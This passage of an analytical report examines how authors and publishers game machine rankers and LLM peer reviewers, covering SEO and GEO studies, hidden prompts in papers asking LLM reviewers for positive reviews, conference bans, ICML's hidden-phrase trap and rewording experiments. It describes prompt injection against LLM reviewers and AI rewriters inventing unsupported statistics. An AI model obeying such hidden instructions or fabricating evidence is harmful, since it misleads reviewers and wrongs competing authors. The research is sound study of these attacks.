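The most detailed evidence on where this contest has led comes from product reviews. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) repeated 7,392 searches like "best headphones" about every two weeks for most of a year, ending in September 2023. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that covers a fixed collection of popular web pages.

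Affiliate links earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through or buys something. They appeared on 29% of the pages from Google, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with 18% from ChatNoir and about 2% in the whole collection. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text.

The correlation between rank and affiliate links was almost perfect (−0.99), but it was calculated from averages at each rank, so it is weak evidence about any single page. It also doesn't prove that optimization caused the high rankings. Part of the gap between Google and ChatNoir could arise because ChatNoir is worse at finding reviews, which made up 39% of its results and 54% of Google's.

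Google's updates helped temporarily. After an update, some spam sites disappeared and the number of affiliate links fell, but affiliate pages slowly returned before the next one. By the end of the year, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and the most link-heavy pages in Bing's results had almost 70% fewer links. Over the same period, the pages returned by every engine became more repetitive in their vocabulary. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that neither the search engines nor the spammers are winning outright.

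*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) also found little lasting change in quality, using a different set of searches. Between October 2023 and March 2024, almost two thirds of the results for a typical search changed, but the average quality of the sites hardly changed, even though Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study.

SEO has also improved web pages in some ways. In the product-review study, higher-ranked pages were easier to read and had more headings for their length. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) credits white-hat SEO with making sites faster and easier to use, though this is the company's opinion, not a measurement. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) describes how Google began to favor mobile-friendly sites in searches from phones. An owner can satisfy that measure only by building a page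 that works on a phone, so even an owner who cares only about ranking has to improve the page.

Expertise is harder for a ranking system to check. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites that found people perceived less expertise in the more heavily optimized pages. Optimization seems to have improved the form of web pages more reliably than their substance.

### Papers written for academic search

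Researchers have had their own version of SEO since at least 2010. Beel, Gipp and Wilde (2010), in *Academic Search Engine Optimization (ASEO)*, advised authors to choose a few keywords, put them in the title, and repeat them in the abstract and text as often as possible without annoying readers. They also recommended a standard section structure and figures with machine-readable text. Some of this helps readers too. Repeating keywords probably did little in Google Scholar, because their own studies had found that its rankings depended heavily on title words and citation counts, and hardly at all on how often a term appeared in the full text.

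When Beel and colleagues submitted an earlier study of Google Scholar's ranking to a conference, a reviewer objected that it seemed to encourage researchers to write papers for the ranking. They replied that optimization helps search engines identify what papers are about, and predicted that academic search engines would come to manage spam as web search engines had. Later evidence from product reviews makes the comparison with web search engines less reassuring than it was in 2010.

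Google Scholar was easy to fool when Beel and Gipp (2010) tested it with altered copies of published articles in *On the Robustness of Google Scholar Against Spam*. Keywords that readers couldn't see could make an article appear in unrelated searches, much as authors can now hide prompts for an LLM in a paper. Google Scholar also counted references that the researchers had added after publication, so an author could have inflated the citation counts it used to rank articles. The test didn't measure how many authors did so. It also concerned how people find published papers, whereas a machine reviewer can affect whether a paper is published at all.

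### Writing for AI answer engines

ChatGPT, Perplexity and similar services now retrieve web pages and pass them to an LLM, which writes an answer and cites some of its sources. Adapting pages so that they get cited is called generative engine optimization (GEO). GEO is the closest web parallel to writing for a machine reviewer, because in both cases an LLM reads the text.

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, had an LLM rewrite one of the five pages in nine ways, and measured how much of GPT-3.5's answer drew on that page. They reported visibility gains of up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, traces this figure mainly to added quotations, which raised the page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. Making the text more fluent raised the share to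 24.7%, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

Martinez stresses that the experiment assumed the engine had already found the page. In another test that included the search step, rewriting the body of pages reduced their final citations by about 6%, because the engine found the rewritten pages less often. This limitation matters less in peer review, because a venue gives the machine reviewer every paper it has to assess.

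Standard rewrites often fail even when the LLM already has the text. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods in six domains, such as retail products and news, and found a significant improvement in only three of the 54 combinations. For retail products, the best method moved a source up by 0.36 places on average, while putting the source first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77. All three improvements were with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and none of the methods worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the most promising methods, the average gain fell towards zero as more competitors used them, as it does for authors when they all reword their papers and places are limited.

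Methods that learn from an LLM's responses seem to do better. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that a system built on learned preferences raised visibility without making the engine's answers less useful. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on real web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had one original product and five rewritten versions with the same specifications and almost the same price. CORE, a method that revises a text repeatedly using an LLM's rankings, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

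CORE had also used ChatGPT's rankings as feedback in the last stage of its revisions, which partly explains its good result with ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly, usually ranked CORE's versions last and most often preferred the originals, so tuning a text to one model can lower its ranking with another.

Kong and colleagues also ran an automatic check for numbers that contradicted the specifications or had no support in them. It flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions, including all 80 from a method that adds statistics. Adding such numbers to a research paper would be fabrication, not a presentation-only revision.

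Publishers can also misjudge what works. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) analyzed 468,037 citations in answers to commercial questions. In their main dataset, pages with an FAQ block had 18% more citations than other pages. The advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website, because popular sites used such blocks more often. Pages that closely matched the questions people asked still did better. Authors could make the same mistake by copying the style of papers from successful groups, which could spread a useless habit through a field.

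Vendors already sell generative engine optimization (GEO). Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two articles from a Chinese vendor to promote a fictitious company, then used the accounts that published them to find others that seemed to work together. They identified 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that they inferred were paid promotion. On one platform, Bilibili, "best of" lists and similar recommendation articles grew from 16% of the promotions in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI assistants added web search.

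Tang and colleagues put questions to nine AI assistants and found that accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% under a broader definition that also includes independent coverage of the clients. The assistants often named the clients, but they didn't name clients with more articles more often, so the study doesn't show that the promotion worked. The sellers adapted after a national television broadcast in March 2026 used ranked lists to illustrate the practice. Ranked-list titles fell from 50% of the Bilibili promotions in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common.

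### How far the comparison holds

Authors can get feedback faster than web publishers can, but not from the venue's reviewer. A web publisher has no copy of Google to experiment on, so it must change the live page and wait for its ranking to move. Google may be making rankings harder to track. *User First Intelligence* cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown altered results to software it suspects of tracking them. Authors can practise on a commercial LLM, but the venue gives its decision only once, so they learn little about how closely that LLM resembles the venue's reviewer.

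Web publishers get far more public attempts to test a tactic than authors of papers do. They can edit a page every day or post thousands of versions under different names. A conference paper is fixed after the deadline, and authors generally can't submit it to two venues at once. In 2010, Beel and colleagues similarly warned that authors can hardly change an article after publication to test a new tactic. Individual authors therefore learn slowly from real decisions. A field with tens of thousands of submissions a year could learn much faster if authors shared their results.

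Researchers also have more to lose than the GEO network's operators, who could easily abandon a Bilibili account that typically had nine followers. Reviewers may not know who wrote a paper, but the organizers do, and an accepted paper carries its authors' names for decades. This probably deters researchers from crude tricks that would embarrass them if discovered, but it does little to deter smooth rewording, which most venues allow and many readers would welcome. Search engines can lower a page's position on suspicion alone, whereas a conference that rejected a paper for sounding optimized would have to defend that decision to the authors.

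Scientific papers also get a check from human readers that many web pages lack. At AAAI, people read the papers alongside the machine and make the decisions, and after publication other researchers can test a paper's claims or ignore it. These checks protect better against weak papers that get through than against the loss of good papers that a machine filters out before any human expert sees them, as could have happened at Agents4Science.

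Researchers also have a weaker commercial motive than affiliate sites, which can earn money from every extra page and produce each one cheaply. Researchers compete for jobs and grants, and a string of empty papers may eventually count against them. Paper mills, which sell fabricated papers or places in the author list, are an exception. Because product reviews are among the most commercial parts of the web, the findings of Bevendorff and colleagues probably overstate what would happen to papers by ordinary researchers.

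### What to expect for papers

Features that take almost no effort to add will probably lose their value as signs of a good paper. The keywords tag on web pages lost its value this way, and this can happen without anonymous authors or a large commercial industry. The same could happen to a frank limitations section if machine reviewers reward it.

The history of the web also suggests that attempts to stop gaming will hurt some honest authors. Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotional text could penalize small publishers who describe their products honestly, while a lenient one favors those who can produce text in bulk. In peer review, the authors at risk might include those who use an LLM to correct their English. A wrongful penalty could also do them more harm, because a website has many pages and a doctoral student may have only one paper that year.

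Many web pages seem to have become easier to read without their content improving, and the same may happen to papers. That outcome is less certain for papers, because human experts still judge most of them and can object to a weak experiment however clearly the authors describe it. It is more likely where reviewers rely on an LLM's assessment instead of reading closely.

Near-identical spam, like that in product searches, seems unlikely to flood venues that know who their authors are and have people decide which papers to accept. The risk would be more serious if AI made a complete paper as easy to produce as a product review and a venue accepted papers based on machine scores alone.

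In one respect, the scientific literature could fare worse than the web. When Google changes its ranking, the change applies to pages already online, so a site that gained from an old trick can lose its position overnight. A conference that improves its machine reviewer changes only its future decisions. Journals and conferences rarely withdraw a paper without evidence of serious error or misconduct, and skillful wording doesn't count as either. Papers accepted through a loophole would therefore stay in the literature after the venue closed it, and the good papers they displaced would have to be published elsewhere.

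## How have authors and conferences used hidden instructions?

The clearest evidence that authors write for machine reviewers is their use of hidden text, an old trick from the web. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 papers on arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. A hidden prompt is text that a reader doesn't notice but an LLM takes as an instruction. Most of the 17 papers were in computer science, and their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. The prompts were one to three sentences long and typically asked for a positive review or told the LLM not to mention anything negative.

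Gibney (2025), in *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review*, a news story for *Nature*, counted 18 preprints whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nikkei's earlier count of institutions was probably lower because it covered only lead authors. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for phrases typical of hidden prompts and also found 18 preprints. The lists probably overlap heavily, so the counts should not be added together.

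Seven of the 18 prompts in Lin's list were identical, so authors evidently copied them from one another or from a common source. The trend may have started in November 2024, when Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, posted on social media about harsh reviews from reviewers who used LLMs. Lorraine suggested that authors hide "some extra guidance for the LLM" in their papers, according to Smithsonian magazine.

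These counts show that the practice existed, but not how common it was. Conferences receive papers as PDFs, while arXiv encourages authors to upload the source files and lets anyone download them. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the computer scientist Nil Mamano presumes that the authors forgot to remove the prompts before posting their preprints. The counts would leave out authors who remembered or who never posted a preprint. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers, but a search for familiar phrases would miss prompts with unusual wording.

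Experiments show that hidden text can sway machine reviewers, sometimes strongly, though not in every setting. Its effect on real decisions in 2025 is unknown.

### What the authors said

The authors who spoke to reporters disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. An associate professor at KAIST told Nikkei Asia that inserting the prompt was inappropriate, because it encouraged positive reviews even though the rules prohibited AI in reviewing. The professor said the paper, which was due to appear at ICML 2025, would be withdrawn. KAIST said that it had not known about the prompts, did not tolerate them, and would draw up guidelines on AI use. Other authors withdrew papers from conferences or asked arXiv to remove them.

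A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". On this view, text that normally only an AI will read is a check on reviewers who use AI at the many conferences that ban it.

Mamano interviewed an anonymous author who made a similar defence in more detail. This author had a paper rejected after a review that they were fairly confident an LLM had written entirely. The reviewer recommended rejection and didn't respond to follow-up questions. The other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance, and the editors didn't assign another reviewer. The author got the idea of a hidden prompt from a post on X and added one without consulting their co-authors. They compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it, since "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules".

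Lin argues that the wording of the prompts undercuts this defence. A real trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, such as a request to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. All 18 prompts in Lin's list asked for favourable treatment. Lin also finds the defence suspiciously convenient, because the prompt gets the author a good review unless someone notices it, in which case the author can call it an ethical test.

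Lin's argument is convincing, and the hot-sauce comparison supports it. Hot sauce hurts the thief and gives them away, whereas a request for praise hurts other authors competing for the same places. It also produces a favourable review that looks much like any other, and an author who receives one has little reason to report it. When Mamano asked about a neutral prompt, the author said that they hadn't considered one at the time but would use one in hindsight. They still worried that a reviewer who noticed it could avoid the trap, but a neutral prompt can be made discreet without asking for praise.

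The complaint behind the defence is more persuasive. An author who suspected that an LLM had written a damaging review often had little recourse. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, had received a review that still contained a stock ChatGPT sentence, and he at first thought the hidden prompts were brilliant. Lorraine's post also began with the harsh reviews that authors were getting. Many authors who hid prompts probably thought they were correcting for an unfair process, which would explain why some publicly defended what conferences soon classed as misconduct.

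### Misconduct and collusion

Within days of the Nikkei report, ICML's organizers added a statement to the conference's *Publication Ethics* that submitting a paper with a hidden prompt is scientific misconduct if the prompt is meant to obtain a favourable review from an LLM. They rejected the excuse that reviewers were not supposed to use LLMs anyway, pointing out that an author who tries to bribe a reviewer is guilty of misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to accept bribes. They also said that hidden prompts meant only to detect LLM use were acceptable.

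The organizers had learned of the problem after deciding which papers to accept. A preliminary investigation found "a handful of cases" among the accepted papers, which confirms that the prompts had reached a conference's reviewers and weren't only in preprints. The organizers kept those papers in the conference because it was about a week away and the authors had probably made travel arrangements. They contacted the authors and reported them to ICML's oversight committee and board.

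Mamano interviewed an author whose paper contained a hidden prompt. The conference found the prompt before review began and desk-rejected the paper for "scientific misconduct", although its policies did not explicitly mention hidden prompts. The author did not know the prompt was a problem until the rejection.

For 2026, the large AI conferences put their bans on hidden prompts in writing. ICLR treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion. If the prompt leads to a positive LLM-written review, ICLR considers this actual collusion and holds both the authors and the reviewer responsible, on the grounds that the author asked for a favourable review and the reviewer supplied one through the LLM. This partly answers the complaint that only authors face consequences, but a reviewer whose LLM ignored the prompt and wrote a harsh review would be answerable only under ICLR's other rules.

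CVPR also calls hidden prompts attempted collusion and threatens desk rejection and further sanctions. NeurIPS prohibits them along with other attempts to manipulate reviewing. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* has the most severe penalty: one hidden prompt can be grounds for rejecting every submission by the same author, whether or not all the authors knew about it. ICML also keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules and may share it with other conferences or journals that ask. Under such a rule, Mamano's interviewee could also have caused their co-authors' other papers to be rejected.

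ICML's 2026 wording is also broader than its 2025 statement. It forbids text inserted "with the intention to manipulate LLMs" and gives seeking a favourable review as only one example. Read literally, the ban would also cover a neutral trap that an author sets to detect LLM reviewers, which would leave detection to the organizers.

Conferences have published much less about how often they enforce these rules. In its retrospective on that year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) reports 779 desk rejections for violations of all kinds among 19,525 valid submissions. Enforcement of its LLM policies focused on machine-written reviews and references to papers that don't exist, and it gives no figure for hidden prompts. Without counts from several years, it is impossible to tell whether the rules have deterred authors or authors have become better at avoiding detection.

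### A prompt in a published journal paper

The practice continued after the new rules and has spread beyond computer science. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported on a hidden prompt in a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The paper's five authors were affiliated with Northeast Forestry University in China, and its publisher, Taylor & Francis, has since retracted it. According to Tomorrow’s Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), Taylor & Francis said the authors had confirmed adding the prompt to a revised version of the manuscript. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, had drawn public attention to the prompt.

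The prompt stayed in the paper through review, editing and publication, so the journal either had no check for hidden text or had one that failed. This is one of the few cases in which a published paper has been retracted over a hidden prompt. The journal could retract it because the prompt is itself evidence of misconduct.

Retraction Watch also describes a preprint on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in published work, found a prompt for a "balanced but ultimately good review" hidden in one of the preprint's figures. The journal version of the paper doesn't contain the prompt. Lin had found no cases on SSRN in July 2025. These two papers show that the practice is no longer confined to computer scientists posting on arXiv, but they are too few to establish a trend.

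### How ICML caught its reviewers

The organizers of ICML 2026 also used hidden instructions, on a far larger scale than any author. They put them in the PDF of every submission to find out who was breaking Policy A, the ban on LLMs.

As Agarwal and colleagues explain, the organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and randomly drew two for each paper. The hidden text told an LLM to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models did so more than 80% of the time. If both phrases appeared in a review by someone who had agreed not to use LLMs, a person checked it, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text.

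The random draw protects honest reviewers, who are very unlikely to use both phrases by accident because the chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review, across all the reviews written under the ban, at 0.0001. Ordinary AI-text detectors judge style and can't offer such a guarantee. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which they often classed human reviews polished by an LLM as machine-written. Even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations at a conference of ICML's size.

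The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews submitted, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers tied to them. The other 108 reviewers had no such tie to a paper still under review. The organizers deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews.

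ICML had a good case for punishing these reviewers. All of them had agreed to work without LLMs, and the organizers had not assigned the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the more permissive Policy B. But the penalty also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Co-authors lost papers over someone else's review, and area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews. A flag showed only that a reviewer had used an LLM at some point in composing the review, and the organizers stressed that they were not judging the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

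The 506 reviewers were probably a small share of those who broke the ban. Kim and colleagues, who include several of the ICML organizers, surveyed reviewers and chairs anonymously after the conference and received 1,486 responses. Among respondents who had reviewed under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway. People chose whether to respond, so the true share could be higher or lower. The team also ran Pangram's detector, which classified only 52.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. Some of the rest will be human reviews touched up with a grammar tool. Even so, the share of respondents who admitted using an LLM and the share of reviews under the ban not classified as human-written are both far above what the hidden phrases caught. The organizers had expected to catch only some of the most careless cases.

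Authors who requested a human review therefore could not be sure of getting one. Authors had required the no-LLM policy for 7,041 main-track papers, or 29.4%.

### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted the method a few months later, after Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had led the ICML effort, shared it with the organizers. This time, some reviewers objected publicly, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved. She thinks people blame reviewers too much because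 reviewers are the most visible point of failure.

Shah replied that the method was "viable and feasible" and pointed to the hundreds of reviewers it had caught at ICML. He also said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated text without making any effort. Shah isn't a neutral judge of his own project, and people who post complaints on social media aren't a representative sample, so neither is a good guide to what most reviewers think.

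Auer noticed hidden text in the first of his eight assigned papers, assumed the authors had put it there, and initially flagged and rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag only after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it on Reddit. He worried that other reviewers might have rejected papers without realizing who had inserted the text. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organizers' version of her own submission.

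Blaming the authors was a reasonable mistake. After 2025, a reviewer who finds a hidden prompt has good reason to suspect them, and CVPR tells its reviewers to report suspected cases immediately. The NeurIPS committee said it replied to every reviewer who noticed the prompts and told them not to penalize the paper, but a reviewer who marked a paper down without contacting anyone would not have received that reply. Telling all reviewers in advance that the organizers had put hidden prompts in every paper would have prevented most of these errors, but it would also have warned the reviewers the prompts were meant to catch.

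The evidence at NeurIPS is also harder to assess. The telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which many people would write without any help. One such phrase would prove nothing, so the strength of the evidence depends largely on how the organizers chose and combined the phrases. The committee declined to discuss this, saying doing so would make the method less effective. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published figures comparable to ICML's, either for reviewers caught or for papers wrongly rejected.

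### Why hidden prompts were easy to ban

ICML 2025 prohibited reviewers from using LLMs to produce reviews, yet some of its accepted papers contained instructions to an LLM. Their authors evidently expected some reviewers to ignore the ban, and the 2026 survey suggests that this expectation was realistic. A ban may weaken the incentive to write for machines, but it doesn't remove it as long as authors doubt that reviewers will comply.

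Conferences could agree quickly to prohibit hidden prompts because the tactic is crude. Text that people can't see has no honest use for a human reader, so a conference can forbid it without judging anyone's writing style. Organizers can search for it automatically, and a hidden request for a positive review leaves little doubt about the motive. An author who hides a prompt in an ICML submission now risks every paper they have submitted, and can benefit only if a reviewer feeds the paper to an LLM.

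Authors who stop using hidden prompts can still try to influence machine reviewers by rewording the visible text, with little risk of punishment. NeurIPS describes this practice as a "gray zone."

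## How much can rewording alone raise a machine reviewer's score?

Three experiments published in May and June 2026 tested how much rewording alone could raise a paper's score. In one, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. In another, they rose for 36% of papers but fell for 22%. All three simulated both the authors and the reviewers, so they show how machine reviewers respond to reworded papers, but not how many authors reword their papers this way or whether doing so has gotten anyone into a conference.

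### What the experiments changed and counted

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, had an LLM revise more than 500 unpublished preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The LLM could freely rewrite framing sections such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, and could rephrase the methods and results without changing the facts, but it could not change the data, figures, equations or proofs. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini reviewed the papers under ICLR's guidelines, three times per version. The system used these reviews to guide the next revision and kept a revision only if it beat the best version so far. A paper counted as a success if its average score rose by at least one point.

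Lin Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. One kind of rewording kept the meaning exactly, another rewrote the abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third overstated the contribution. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed each version eight times. The researchers counted a paper as a success if its average score rose by a statistically significant amount. The main results cover 80 rejected conference papers, half submitted to ICLR 2025 and half written by AI and submitted to Agents4Science. Another 20 papers came from *Nature Communications*.

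In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system that several language-processing conferences share. About a third of the papers had been rejected. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, reviewed the papers and revised them over ten rounds. In the strictest setting, it could make only superficial edits. The team compared the tenth version's score with the original's and counted any change, however small.

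| Study | What could change | Machine reviewers | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Framing throughout the paper; wording of methods and results | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Average of three scores up by at least 1 point out of 10 | 75.1% of papers; average gain of 1.21 across all papers |
| Lin Li and colleagues | Abstract only | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | Statistically significant rise in the average of eight scores | About 38% of rejected conference papers, with the best of three rewordings; average gain of 0.88 (GPT) or 1.31 (Gemini) among the successes |
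| *Review Arcade* | Superficial edits throughout the paper | Qwen3.6-35B | Any rise after ten rounds, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 36% up, 42% unchanged, 22% down |

### How far scores rose

Yang and colleagues found that rewording raised average scores from 3.80 to 5.27 with Sonnet 4, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5-mini. On ICLR's scale, 3 means reject, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 is a clear accept. Rewording therefore brought the average paper to the borderline, where small differences in score matter most, but not to a clear accept.

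Lin Li and colleagues report average gains of 0.88 and 1.31 points, counting only the papers for which rewording succeeded. If the other papers gained nothing, the average over all papers would be roughly 0.3 points with GPT 5.4 Mini and 0.5 with Gemini 3 Flash, which is still a lot for a change to one paragraph. Rewording succeeded for more than 50% of the papers that the machine reviewer had first scored as clear rejections and for less than 30% of borderline ones.

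Rewording had weaker effects on the *Nature Communications* papers. Gemini 3 Flash gave significantly higher scores to four of the 20, with an average gain of 0.66 points, and GPT 5.4 Mini to only one, which gained a full point. The team tested only the rewrite from a summary on these papers. They suggest that length explains part of the difference, since these papers were about twice as long and the abstract made up only 1.5% of the text. The papers had also already passed peer review, so they may have had less to gain. The journal doesn't ask its referees for a numerical score, so the test is weak evidence of how rewording would affect reviews there.

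In *Review Arcade*, superficial edits helped rejected papers more than accepted ones. Among rejected papers, 42% of scores rose and 19% fell, compared with 33% and 24% among accepted papers. Hatzel and colleagues also let the model make any change to get the paper accepted, including inventing evidence. This did no better, with 36% of scores rising and 28% falling. They suspect that the added material contradicted the rest of the paper, or that safety training kept the model from inventing much. The model rarely fabricated anything outright and mostly expanded the description of the methods.

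### Why praise is easier to win than criticism is to remove

Yang and colleagues also had an LLM compare the text of the reviews before and after each round of revision. Reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86.1% of rounds. Criticism became milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in the other 31.6%. In nearly a fifth of rounds, the reviewer both praised the paper more and criticized it more. Criticism also became harsher in 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose.

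A likely reason is that a reviewer can take a description of a paper's strengths straight from the paper. Rewording can't supply a missing experiment, and a paragraph explaining its absence may draw attention to it. The figures depend on the judgment of Sonnet 4.5, which compared the reviews, including those it had written. But when the team tested it on pairs of human reviews with clearly different ratings, it judged the direction of the difference correctly at least 85% of the time.

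One paper in the study shows both effects. It proposed a way to measure how well simplified versions of a dataset preserve the original, and tested the measure on two datasets with five methods. Sonnet 4.5 gave it a 3 and listed six weaknesses. After the rewording, Sonnet 4.5 gave it a 6 and raised its marks for soundness, presentation and contribution each from 2 to 3, although the datasets, methods and numerical results were the same.

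The first review criticized the paper for using only two datasets, too few for a leading conference. The revised paper called them "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated the phrase as praise, though it still listed the narrow scope of the experiments as a weakness. Of the six original criticisms, three disappeared and three became milder. The two new criticisms were about limitations that the revised paper itself had mentioned.

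One of the criticisms that disappeared was that the paper didn't analyze how much computing the method needed. A human reviewer would have dropped it too, because the revised discussion included that analysis. The rise in the soundness mark is harder to defend, because the revised paper had no new evidence. Its main theoretical addition formally restated a relationship that was already in the original.

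Rewording also had limits. Yang and colleagues found that when a paper's problems came from concrete gaps in the experiments, such as a single dataset or no test under real conditions, its score leveled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. These papers would still have ended up just below the threshold, so missing evidence did affect the machine reviewers' scores. But the plateau is only a tendency, since the example with two datasets reached 6.

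### Why the numbers differ

The method of revision explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues tried several methods on the same subset of papers, with the same two Claude models as reviewers. Their full system raised scores by 1.53 points with Sonnet 4 and 1.02 with Sonnet 4.5. Repeatedly revising only the abstract raised them by 0.46 and 0.27. A single rewrite of the whole paper, modeled on the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, raised them by 0.33 and 0.25, less than a quarter of the full system's gains.

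The comparison also tested a method in which an LLM revised the whole paper over the same number of rounds, but without a search tailored to the reviewer's reactions. This method gained 0.90 and 0.55 points, more than half of the full system's gains. An author who repeatedly asks an LLM for a review and revises accordingly could therefore get much of the benefit without thinking of it as gaming the reviewer.

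The results also depend on how a study handles failed revisions. Yang and colleagues kept fewer than a third of their revisions. *Review Arcade* compared the first version with the last, so any harm done along the way counted against the result. Real authors would probably keep their best version, so Yang and colleagues' design is more realistic for someone determined to raise a score.

The definitions of success are more similar than they look. The smallest rise on ACL Rolling Review's scale is half a point, an eighth of its four-point range. The one-point rise that Yang and colleagues required is a ninth of ICLR's range. But an average of three reviews fluctuates less than a single review, so a rise of that size is stronger evidence in an average. Lin Li and colleagues used a statistical test whose result depends on how consistent a gain is as well as its size, so a small gain can pass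 and a large one can fail.

The studies also tested different kinds of papers. About two thirds of those in *Review Arcade* had been accepted, while Lin Li and colleagues used rejected papers for their main results. Yang and colleagues excluded papers that LLMs had scored very low or very high, so their average gain applies to middling papers, and very weak or excellent ones might gain less.

### Would the scores have risen anyway?

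A paper's first score may be low partly through bad luck. If so, a second score would probably be higher even if nobody changed a word, an effect called regression to the mean. Machine reviewers' scores vary enough for this to matter. Hatzel and colleagues ran four open models three times on each paper with the same prompt, and the scores differed for 40.5% of papers, and by more than half a point for 22.1%.

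*Review Arcade* includes the most useful check, in which the model rescored the unedited papers ten times and the last score was compared with the first. It was higher for 27% of papers, lower for 28% and the same for 45%. Scores therefore often changed without any editing, but they were about as likely to fall as to rise. With superficial edits, the share of papers whose score rose was about 9 percentage points higher than without edits, and the share whose score fell was about 6 points lower. The effect of the edits is therefore much smaller than the figure of 36% suggests.

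Luck can't explain the results of Yang and colleagues in the same way. Their reviewers were far more consistent, partly because the team set the Claude models to vary little. Repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points. Choosing the best of eight versions will sometimes favor one that got lucky reviews, but with so little variation and three reviews per version, that would add perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 points to the average. The remaining gain of about a point must come from the revisions.

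Chance is a somewhat bigger concern for the study by Lin Li and colleagues. They counted a paper as a success if any of three rewordings passed a test that a rewording with no effect would pass up to 5% of the time. As many as 15% of papers could therefore have counted as successes by chance alone. That is well below the study's 38%, so most of the result probably stands.

Their finding that clear rejections are the easiest to turn around is less secure, because they grouped the papers by first score and then measured the change from that same score. Ming Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions to sound either more or less favorable and saw a similar pattern, with low first scores tending to rise and high ones to fall. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, as would the limits of the scale, since a paper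 that scores 2 has little room to drop. Weak papers may still gain more from rewording, but these comparisons probably exaggerate the difference.

### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

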